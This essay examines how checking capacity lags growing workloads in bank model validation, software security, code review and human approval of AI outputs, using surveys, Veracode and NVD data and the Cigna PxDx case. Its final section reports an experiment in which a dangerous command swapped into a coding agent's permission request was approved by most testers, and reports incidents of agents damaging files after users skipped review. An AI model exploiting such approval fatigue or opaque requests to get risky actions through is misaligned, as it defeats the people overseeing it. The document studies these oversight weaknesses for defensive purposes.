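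Some of the growth in AI systems at US banks has probably shifted from the validated list to separate lists, though nobody has measured how much. The shift may still be modest, because only 29 percent of ProSight's respondents had reached the stage of continuously operating and monitoring any AI use case, and only 11 percent used agents. ProSight's summary does not give the number of systems on the separate lists. A bank would need to publish the length of both lists for several years, and the number of systems validated from each, to settle the question.

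### More models, about the same number of people

Banks of all sizes told ProSight that they had too few staff, including validators and support staff, to work as they would like. The main barriers to more validation were cost (69 percent), talent (55 percent) and resources (55 percent), with similar proportions in the two previous years. Risk.net found that model risk managers were taking on a growing AI workload with flat resources. Another Risk.net summary of the same study mentions resource cuts, so some teams have probably shrunk.

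ProSight's staffing responses are slightly weaker evidence than the workload figures, because people asked about staffing usually want more of it, and most of the respondents would be asking for colleagues. McKinsey found that validations at European banks had risen by more than 10 percent in a year, and that about 80 percent of the banks expected more models to need validation in the next. At 10 percent annual growth with no new hires, a team that was 83 percent busy would be fully occupied in just under two years, unless automation made each validation faster.

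Three-quarters of the banks in Deloitte's sample assigned less than 5 percent of their validation staff to AI models, which would be fewer than two people in a team of 40. Validation teams also tend to be smaller than development teams. Among large banks, 54 percent had more than 100 people developing models, but only 16 percent had that many validating them.

Banks have moved faster on firm-wide rules for AI than on checking each system. Deloitte found that the share of AI-using banks without a policy on generative AI fell from 58 to 18 percent between 2023 and 2025. Three in four of those banks used generative AI, yet even among the large ones, fewer than half had validated any use of it. McKinsey found the same pattern. Twenty-nine percent of banks had updated their governance for the risks of generative AI, 18 percent had standards for validating it, and 4 percent had built tools to do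 so.

McKinsey's percentages on generative AI probably come from only about 28 banks, so they are less precise than they look. Each figure it gives (4, 14, 18, 25, 29, 32, 36 and 43 percent) matches a whole number of banks divided by 28 and rounded. On that basis, the 4 percent with validation tools may be a single bank, seven banks would have a dedicated team for validating generative and agentic AI, and only five would have standards for such a team to apply.

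### Are banks checking too much or too little?

Risk.net's *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* reports that banks that want lighter checks complain of using up scarce resources to validate models of limited importance, and fear that their teams cannot meet internal and regulatory demands. ProSight's results give the complaint some support. If more than half of institutions review every tier once a year, a model's tier has little effect on how often they review it. Ethics boards that were stricter than the rules required also created unnecessary work for themselves.

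The regulators made a similar case when they issued SR 26-2. They called the use of models essential to keeping banks competitive, and wrote that a bank with simple operations may not need as much rigour as a complex one. A bank with a fixed number of validators will usually be safer if they spend less time on a model that forecasts branch visitors so that they have more time for the one that forecasts loan losses.

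The saving is real only if the hours move to riskier models, and ProSight, an association, doubts there will be hours to spare. Its *The Model Risk Questions Senior Leaders Should Be Asking* warns that a more targeted approach does not automatically reduce the workload, because the number and complexity of models keep growing. Banks are also giving validators other things to check. Sixty percent of ProSight's respondents now put tools that are not models under the model risk programme, up from 38 percent a year earlier.

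Lighter checks also depend on somebody noticing when an immaterial model becomes material. The car-loan model might start on a pilot portfolio of $20 million, which the bank reasonably treats as immaterial. Two years later the portfolio could have grown to $600 million with no change to the model. Under SR 26-2, the bank is expected to monitor for this, but monitoring is the check that busy staff can skip without anyone noticing. An annual review makes someone open the file and see the new figure.

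Several small models can together create a large risk. If 20 models each affect $50 million of lending and all rely on the same vendor's estimates of income, an error in those estimates affects $1 billion. The regulators ask banks to assess this combined risk, including shared data and assumptions. A bank that keeps only a name and a performance chart for each immaterial model may have no record of which ones share a vendor.

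There is little evidence on how much routine reviews find, which would help banks decide whether to cut them. In ProSight's survey, 82 percent said that a review can lead to a new finding, and 68 percent said that reviews sometimes lead to a revalidation. If a finding were severe enough, 40 percent would pause the model until someone fixed it. These answers do not show how often reviews have these results, or whether reviews of low-tier models ever find anything important. A bank could find out by using its own records to calculate the number of serious findings per hour of review in each tier over the past five years. That would be a much better basis for cutting reviews than the complaint that there are too many.

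Political opponents of the lighter approach are more concerned with examiners than with validators. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct the oversight needed for AI-enabled threats. Pape's (2026) *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* reports that state attorneys general have gone to Congress. Federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and the attorneys general wanted lawmakers to move in the opposite direction.

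### What examiners now have to work with

Supervisors kept asking banks about AI after leaving it out of SR 26-2. In June 2026, The Daily Record (2026) cited a source who said that AI came up in every bank examination. Regulators were asking how banks used it but were not yet telling them what to do. By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI's risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

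On November 4 the OCC issued its framework for examiners. The term "Super Intelligence" comes from an October executive order. It covers the same technologies as before, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the new name does not mean the OCC believes banks are using systems more intelligent than people. OCC staff used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed and approved it.

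The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Suppose a bank's customer service agent can refund fees of up to $50. The examiner would look at what the bank allows the agent to do (purpose), what would follow if it refunded the wrong people (risk), what stops it from paying $500 (control), and who watches it and answers for it (oversight). Resilience is the bank's ability to shut the agent off and keep serving customers by other means. Assurance is the evidence, such as test results and audit reports, that all these arrangements still work.

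A bank that followed the whole framework would have far more to check than most banks do today. According to Morrison Foerster, the suggestions include a complete inventory, an assessment of each use case before deployment, and another after any material change. Each use would be reviewed separately, as McKinsey also recommends, so the fifty departments sharing one language model would need fifty assessments. But the OCC says only that a bank "may" or "could" do these things.

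The OCC also lets the scope, frequency and independence of validation vary with the possible consequences, how fast the system changes, whether it gives the same answer to the same input, and how far it depends on models that a vendor continuously updates. These factors could justify more validation or less. If a vendor updates a system every month, one bank might decide to test it every month, while another might decide that formal validation is pointless for something that changes so often and only monitor it.

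The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. In its view, AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as credit, compliance and operational risk. This fits awkwardly with the separate AI inventories and committees that banks have been setting up. A separate inventory does no harm as long as someone passes the results of model checks to the people who manage credit risk.

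State regulators acted earlier, in September, when their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. Most of these banks are far below the $30 billion in assets at which SR 26-2 becomes most relevant, so the playbook covers many banks for which the federal agencies have said least about model risk. It may also cause a shortage of reviewers at small banks too, where one person may handle model risk along with several other jobs.

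Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use their existing tools to make sure AI operates safely. The questions examiners ask plausibly suit AI, but banks may be unable to answer them, since 44 percent of ProSight's respondents did not monitor or test individual AI use cases at all, and a third of Risk.net's banks kept no logs for their generative AI models.

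When the federal agencies issued SR 26-2 in April 2026, they said they planned "in the near future" to publish a request for information on model risk management, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites banks and the public to comment before regulators write new guidance. There was no sign of it by early December, more than seven months later. Most banks in Risk.net's study expect scrutiny of model risk to ease in the US and tighten in Europe, and the delay doesn't contradict that.

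In November the agencies did extend the comment period on another proposal, for new guidance about managing risk from outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). This guidance could matter as much to validators as the missing request, because 88 percent of institutions in ProSight's survey outsourced some part of the life of their models. Only 2 percent said vendors do very well or extremely well at describing the parts of a model that customers cannot see. Almost half said no more than a tenth of their vendors supplied evidence of independent validation.

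Banks rarely drop vendors that withhold information. Ninety-six percent had not ended a vendor relationship for this reason in the past three years. Will Kutteh, who directs ProSight's Model Validation Consortium, explains that building the models in-house can cost too much. More often, banks record a finding against the model, reconsider its risk rating or monitor it more frequently, so the extra work tends to fall on their own model risk teams.

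## Code review and unfixed flaws in software security

Software security teams automated much of their checking years ago. A scanner can read a whole application and list hundreds of possible flaws, so a few specialists can test far more software than they could read. But people still have to decide what each finding means, and usually have to change the code. The longest queue in software security is of known flaws waiting to be fixed, whereas ethics boards and bank validators have queues of cases waiting to be checked.

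### From scan to fix

Suppose the insurer's own developers build the website where customers upload photographs of a damaged car. The insurer can scan the site for security flaws in three ways. Static analysis reads the code without running it. Dynamic analysis attacks the running site from outside. Software composition analysis lists the open-source libraries the site uses and looks up each one in a database of known flaws.

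Each result is a finding, a report that some part of the site may be unsafe. During triage, someone decides whether the finding is real, how much damage an attacker could do with it (severity) and how easily (exploitability). Real flaws then go to the developers who own the code, because a fix has to remove the flaw without breaking the site. The next scan checks whether the fix worked.

The firm can also accept the risk and record an exception, ideally with a reason and an expiry date. Many firms force this choice with a checkpoint before release. Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023), a study of security practice at 130 firms, found that 91 percent had some kind of security checkpoint and that a growing number enforced them and tracked exceptions. If exceptions are easy to get, an overloaded firm can release on time without breaking its own rules, much like the exception for urgent needs in banking.

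The scanning company Veracode calls a known flaw "security debt" once it has gone unfixed for more than a year. The debt is critical if the flaw is also severe and easy to exploit.

### Specialists per developer

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a study that began in 2008 with nine firms. Its assessors interview people at each firm and record which security practices the firm uses. Firms choose to take part, so participants probably care more about security than most firms do. Black Duck, which sells security testing tools, now publishes the results.

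McGraw (2016), in *Four Software Security Findings*, reports that the 78 firms in the sixth edition, BSIMM6, had on average one software security group member for every 75 developers, though his percentage, 1.51, works out to one per 66. This is an average of the firms' ratios, so a firm with 23 developers counts as much as one with 35,000. The firms together had 1,084 group members for 287,006 developers, or one per 265.

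Firms with the most security practices had fewer security group members per developer. The top 11 averaged 29 members for 10,000 developers, or one per 345, while the bottom 11 averaged one per 176. The top firms also averaged 118 security champions, who are developers, architects and others outside the group who help with security.

Later editions of BSIMM are easy to misread because their counts of security professionals include champions. For BSIMM15, Black Duck announced that 11,100 security professionals were helping 270,000 developers, or one for every 24, compared with the old figure of one per 75. This does not show that staffing tripled, because Black Duck's previous edition gave the same total of 11,100 and showed that about 7,500 of them were champions.

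| | BSIMM6 | BSIMM14 | BSIMM15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 78 | 130 | 121 |
| Developers | 287,006 | about 270,000 | about 270,000 |
| Security group members | 1,084 | about 3,600 | combined total only |
| Group members and champions | 3,195 | 11,100 | 11,100 |
| Developers per group member | 265 | 75 | combined total only |
| Developers per member or champion | 90 | 24 | 24 |

On a like-for-like count, staffing improved from one group member per 265 developers to one per 75. Some of the improvement comes from a shift toward smaller participating firms, which tend to have more specialists per developer. The average participant in BSIMM14 had 2,100 developers, down from 3,700. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the average group doubled from 14 people to 28. BSIMM15 reports the same staff and developer totals as BSIMM14 despite covering nine fewer firms, so these totals are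 poor evidence of any change between those two years.

The average of the firms' own ratios of security group members to developers changed little for years. InformIT puts it at 1.13 percent for an early set of 26 firms, or one member per 88 developers. It was one per 75 in BSIMM9 and one per 73 in BSIMM10, according to Security Boulevard's *BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019). Security groups thus grew roughly in step with the number of developers they served, while ethics boards did not keep up with their growing caseloads.

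But the ratio of security specialists to developers doesn't measure how much software the specialists must cover. BSIMM6 firms had 24 applications per 100 developers. Digital IT News' *Black Duck Releases BSIMM16 on AI and Compliance Shifts in AppSec* reports that BSIMM16 covers 111 organisations with 223,700 developers and about 91,200 applications, which is about 41 per 100 developers. If AI doubles the code each developer writes, a group that keeps one specialist per 75 developers has half as much time for each change.

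### How long flaws stay open

Veracode's *2025 State of Software Security* (2025) gives the average time to fix a flaw as 59 days in the first volume of the series, 171 in the tenth and 252 in the fifteenth. Veracode's customers seem to be getting slower at fixing flaws, but the size of the change is doubtful.

Veracode says that this comparison covers only static scans, yet it also reports a half-life of 252 days for all three kinds of scan together. A half-life is the time developers take to fix half of the flaws, counting flaws that are still open. A simple average covers only closed flaws, so it looks shorter. Veracode criticises simple averages for this reason, but does not explain in its retrospective how it calculated the 59 and 171 days. If those were simple averages, part of the 193-day increase comes from a change of method. The customers also changed, and the number of tested applications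 grew from about 1,600 in the first volume to 457,000 in the fifteenth.

The newest figures, from Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), are easier to compare with the previous year's.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of a flaw | 252 days | 243 days |
| Applications with any flaw | 80% | 78% |
| Flaws that are both severe and easy to exploit | 8.3% | 11.3% |
| Applications with security debt | 42% | 49% |
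| Organisations with security debt | 74% | 82% |
| Organisations with critical security debt | 50% | 60% |

Security debt spread even though developers fixed flaws slightly faster. The figure of 82 percent of organisations with security debt sounds worse than it is, because an organisation with one long-unfixed flaw counts the same as one with ten thousand. The share of applications with security debt is more informative, although it also ignores how many flaws each application has.

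Old flaws are the main difficulty. At the pace implied by the 243-day half-life, about 12 percent of flaws would still be open after two years and fewer than 1 percent after five, but Veracode found 28 percent and 10 percent, respectively. Developers seem to fix the easy or recent flaws and leave the rest. Triage by risk made little difference. In Veracode's 2025 data, the half-life of critical flaws was only about a month shorter than that of less severe ones.

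Veracode blames unfixed flaws on a shortage of fixing capacity, which it measures as the share of flaws fixed in a month. The text of its 2026 report puts this at about 10 percent for the median organisation. That looks too high, because the report's chart has a midpoint of about 4.4 percent of flaws per application, and a year earlier 10 percent was the mark of the best quarter of organisations.

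Veracode adds that when organisations find flaws faster than they fix them, and the percentage of open flaws they fix stays flat, "the backlog inevitably grows". At a flat percentage, however, the backlog grows only to a limit. If a team receives 100 new flaws a month and fixes 10 percent of its open flaws each month, its backlog levels off at 1,000, when it is fixing 100 a month. If new flaws then triple, the backlog levels off at 3,000, but only if developers also fix three times as many each month. A team with fixed hours cannot do that, so its backlog grows for as long as flaws keep arriving at that rate.

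Half-lives and debt also leave out information that a board would want. Veracode counts a flaw as open until a scan confirms the fix, so its figures do not distinguish risks that managers accepted for good reasons from flaws that everybody forgot. A false alarm that nobody closed would also count as open. The figures exclude software that customers never scan and any attacks that the open flaws made possible.

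Fix counts can also mislead. While preparing the 2026 data, Veracode noticed applications that closed thousands of findings in a single scan. Developers had scanned the wrong files and then rescanned the right ones, which made every missing finding look fixed. The largest 0.01 percent of these events accounted for more than a tenth of all closed findings, and Veracode excluded mass closures from its analysis. A firm that takes its fix rate straight from a scanner's dashboard could count such findings as fixed without noticing.

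Veracode also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells the scans and an AI tool that repairs flaws, and its 2026 report recommends buying AI-assisted repair and ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. As with the surveys of AI governance, the report's wording deserves more suspicion than its numbers, which include improvements that do not help Veracode's case.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

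Scanners never replaced code review, in which one developer reads another's changes. The author submits the changes as a pull request and merges them into the main codebase after approval. AI tools have put reviewers under the kind of pressure that scanners put on developers who fix flaws.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study attributes about a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the study cannot separate the effect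 of AI from other causes there. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more active developers. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
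| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests was also growing. If the share that went without human review rose from 11 to 32 percent while the total tripled, the number of unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. People seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful review, which covered a shrinking share of the code.

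Review also took longer where people still did it. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge and drew about 9 percent more human comments.

This delay is hard to see in the company-wide figures. Among all merged pull requests, the slowest tenth took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025, and that threshold then fell. Among those that received a written comment, the threshold rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall threshold fell because more pull requests skipped careful review, so a manager looking only at the average turnaround would have wrongly thought that reviewers had caught up.

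The company is an unusually favourable place for AI because it set no limits on spending for AI tools and many of its code repositories were new. Output gains were small in the older repositories. Whether another company would see the same drop in review probably depends on how much of its code AI writes. By the end, AI wrote about 90 percent of pull requests at this company.

Public code shows a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The share of ordinary pull requests with a formal human review held at about 80 percent, while the share for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted pull requests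 and 46 percent for the rest.

The fall in the second group may also involve AI, because the method detects only AI use that leaves a trace. Alternatively, reviewers who face more code may write less about all of it. Comments per line is also an imperfect measure, because a long file of generated code needs fewer comments per line than a short, intricate change.

AI helps developers review code as well as write it. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand the pull requests they reviewed or to guide their review. But 89 percent also checked whether the AI's comments were valid, which adds a task. Developers who used AI for reviewing still had difficulty with review volume, though the interviews suggest that this volume may have led them to adopt AI.

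### Does a steady revert rate mean that review held up?

Developers can revert a merged change that causes problems by undoing it with another pull request. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while human review decreased.

There is a fair case that nothing important was lost. If reviewers had been catching serious faults, halving the share of pull requests with written comments should have let more of them through, and some would have forced a revert. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated reviewers were examining most of the code by then and may have caught what colleagues used to catch. About half of all pull requests were approved without comment even before AI adoption, so some of the lost human reviews may have been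 worth very little.

A revert happens only when someone notices a fault quickly and finds it easier to undo the change than to repair it. Security flaws are rarely noticed quickly. A login page that leaks passwords in response to an unusual request can pass its tests and work normally for users, perhaps for years, until an attacker sends that request. Developers also often fix a bad change with another change instead of reverting it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold at the company, while pull requests of all kinds rose 1.8-fold. Because He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, they could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones from AI.

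Fast growth in pull requests also makes the revert rate look lower. A revert in April may undo a change from an earlier month, when there were fewer pull requests, but the calculation divides by April's larger total. Reverts per developer did rise, by 1.4 times.

Even if the fault rate were truly constant, the work would increase. If one pull request in a hundred contains a security flaw, 3.1 times as many pull requests bring 3.1 times as many flaws, and the load formula uses the number of flaws, not the rate. The people who triage and fix them would need to roughly triple their output to keep up.

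He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they acknowledge that problems may be building up unseen. That seems right, and a revert rate can support little more. The company could learn more by running the same scanner on samples of code merged before and after the change and comparing serious flaws per thousand lines.

Direct evidence on security flaws in AI-written code is limited relative to the amount of commentary. In Veracode's 2025 tests, AI-generated code failed 86 percent of the time on cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. Those tests used models that are now more than a year old. Veracode also suspects that AI contributed to the rise in severe, easily exploited flaws in 2026, but it did not measure AI's effect, partly because AI-written code carries no label.

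There are more studies of general code quality, but their findings conflict. He and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2026), who found that AI-generated code introduces technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder, and Popescu and colleagues (2026), who found that code written by agents gets rewritten more often. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues (2026), in which developers had no more difficulty maintaining code co-written with AI. None of these findings establishes how many exploitable security flaws the code contains.

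### More code, slightly more software

Some of the extra code never reaches users, which limits the harm from thin review. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They found that the effects of adopting a tool shrink at each step from typing code to publishing software.

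| What the developer produced | After adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The paper attributes the pattern to human bottlenecks. AI makes code easy to produce, but people still review pull requests and manage releases, and extra code is a poor substitute for their time. In the paper's model, even unlimited automated coding would produce only a limited gain in finished software.

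Two explanations matter for oversight. Review may be delaying or stopping weak code before release. Alternatively, review may be only one of several slow steps, with developers also running short of ideas worth releasing or of users. Demirer and colleagues did not measure review separately, so they cannot tell which explanation is right. They found that more new applications appeared in app marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use in the first three months after launch did not rise.

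The top of the table matters most for reviewers. Dividing the first figure by the third gives about seven times as many lines in each pull request, though this is rough because both figures are averages. The typical pull request at He's company grew much less, so a minority of enormous ones probably accounts for much of the increase. A reviewer can hardly read one of those line by line.

The study covers mainly public code and consumer applications, and it leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use. An internal tool needs no marketplace and often no formal release. The insurer's claims department could start using one the same day its author merged it, so the drop between pull requests and releases may protect a firm's own staff less than it protects the public.

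### Triage at the National Vulnerability Database

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public database that many firms rely on to decide which software flaws to fix first. Software makers and researchers report known flaws as numbered entries called CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). NIST analysts "enrich" these entries with details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Until 2026 they aimed to enrich every entry.

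Vulnerability submissions to NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, about 29 percent a year, and those in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. A backlog began building in early 2024. Analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but at 29 percent annual growth, submissions increase by that much in less than a year and a half. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," said Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

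On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich, or add detail to, every flaw in its National Vulnerability Database (NIST, 2026). It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to have used, which it aims to enrich within one day, and flaws in critical software (SecurityWeek, *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*). It still lists all other flaws but marks them "Lowest Priority".

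NIST has dealt with its workload in four ways. It had already left some entries waiting for up to two years. Its analysts no longer routinely score a flaw that the submitter has already scored. They re-analyse a modified entry only if they know that the change affects their earlier analysis, whereas they used to re-analyse every modified entry. NIST also moved its backlog of entries published before March 1, 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled", which removes them from the queue without anyone analysing them.

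Unlike most overloaded reviewers, NIST announced all this. A firm can look up whether an analyst has examined a flaw and email NIST to request an analysis. NIST also admits that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. If an AI governance team raised its threshold for review without saying so, business units would still believe that someone had checked their systems.

Prioritizing flaws that criminals already exploit is sensible, since those flaws are plainly urgent. But a flaw gets priority this way only after it has harmed someone, so the ranking does little to protect the first victims.

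Firms also still need the analysis that NIST stopped doing. If a library in the insurer's claims website has a low-priority flaw, the security group may have only the severity score from the submitter, which can be the company that made the faulty software. Someone at the insurer must then work out whether the flaw affects the site and how badly, and thousands of other firms that use the library may have to do the same.

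## Human approval of individual AI outputs

Many firms deliberately shift the work of checking AI from specialists to the employees who use it. They review a system lightly before launch, then have an employee approve its outputs, an arrangement known as "human in the loop". In ProSight's 2026 bank survey, 71 percent of respondents named human review as a way they control AI.

Firms rely on human approval of individual outputs partly because generative AI is hard to test in advance. In Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, Sharma, an advocate of validation, concedes that generative AI cannot be tested as exhaustively as conventional models and calls a human in the loop "the single most important control".

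### Load per output

Approvers' work depends on how much the system produces:

*daily checking time = outputs per day × share checked × minutes per check*

Suppose the insurer's claims assistant handles 400 claims a day, and 40 adjusters divide the work of checking them, at three minutes per claim. That takes 20 hours a day, or 5,000 hours over 250 working days. The five-person review team in the earlier example had 6,000 hours a year to cover all the firm's AI systems. Approval still seems to take little time, because each adjuster spends only half an hour a day on it and nobody charges that time to the governance budget.

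| Claims per day | Share checked | Minutes per check | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100% | 3 | 20 |
| 800 | 100% | 3 | 40 |
| 800 | 100% | 1.5 | 20 |
| 800 | 50% | 3 | 20 |

If claims double and the insurer hires no more adjusters, the adjusters must spend less time on each claim or check fewer claims. Managers will probably prefer faster checks, because every claim would still have a named approver. Checking half the claims properly might be safer if the insurer picks the riskier half, but it would have to admit that nobody checked the rest.

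A lighter review before launch saves little by comparison. Cutting it from 30 hours to 20 saves ten hours once, while the adjusters spend ten hours every half day.

Employees who approve individual AI outputs also notice different errors from the specialists they replace. An insurance adjuster knows claims and may notice a repair estimate for the wrong car door. But if the AI assistant underpays one claim in 200, an adjuster who checks ten a day sees about one such claim every four weeks, and she is unlikely to work out that they all involve electric cars. A validator who looks at several hundred closed claims together might notice that pattern.

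The number of people approving AI outputs can grow very quickly. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), a manager at a national government ministry said that 94 percent of its staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing its policies. Each of those employees was deciding, with little guidance, how carefully to check the outputs.

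According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, think human oversight of individual outputs is not enough to manage generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the whole process, as firms would have done before AI.

*Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*, a WatersTechnology article, reports from Risk.net's benchmarking study that only one in five banks use tools to formally monitor how effective these controls are. Four of the six global systemically important banks that answered, whose failure could endanger the financial system, track measures such as hit rates, escalations and errors detected. Two challenger banks, newer rivals to the established lenders, do so too. The others rely on judgement.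 If the four and the two make up the one in five, only about thirty banks answered the question, so the share is approximate.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published figures from internal records of Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses that justify it. Cigna pays if they match; otherwise a medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, signs a denial. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..." Over two months in 2022 the medical directors denied more than 300,000 requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One of them denied 121,000.

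At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Cigna's dashboards listed a target of four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article reprinted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. At that pace, the denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the system's design, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle".

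Cigna calls the reporting a gross mischaracterisation of a simple tool that matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI. It says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the check happens after treatment, and that 94 percent of the claims go through automatically. A doctor can correct the code on a denied claim and resubmit it, and patients who stay within Cigna's network should not usually get a bill.

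These points make a wrong denial less harmful and are consistent with ProPublica's numbers, since 300,000 denials would be 6 percent of five million claims. But they do not explain how a doctor could review a claim in 1.2 seconds. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and did not answer detailed questions about the figures. Matching codes may not need a doctor, but in that case Cigna could have told its members that software decides.

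Cigna's policies said that a medical director decides, and the courts have focused on that promise. Patients sued in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients also lost their remaining claims after Cigna produced evidence that it had never used PxDx on their cases.

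The judge let the other three argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. He held that Cigna could not read its promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also allowed two of them to pursue a claim based on a California law that lets only licensed health professionals deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that, on the patients' account, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

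At that stage a judge assumes that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a March 2027 deadline for the last written arguments on whether the case can become a class action, and the court had set a trial for November 30, 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

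### What people approve when an AI agent asks

AI agents need approval far more often than an insurer's claims software does. A coding agent may ask permission to run a command or change a file, and a developer may answer dozens or hundreds of such requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 percent.

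Many users no longer answer some or all of the permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. By June 2026, half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5 percent among those who had already seen 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so the danger was usually visible in the text.

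Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Developers might look harder at requests that affect their own work, whereas the testers had nothing to lose in a test environment. Anthropic also published the results to support making the automated check the default. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

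People who carefully check one part of an AI agent's work may not carefully check another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review will not catch the consequences of every action, since an agent that reads a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code.

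Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved AI outputs without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve faster. Even so, a firm that trains approvers by showing them past accidents should not expect much from that training alone.

Even an attentive approver could not properly judge some requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file problems involving AI agents and finds that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The insurer's adjusters would have the same problem if the assistant showed them a suggested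 payment without the repair estimate behind it.

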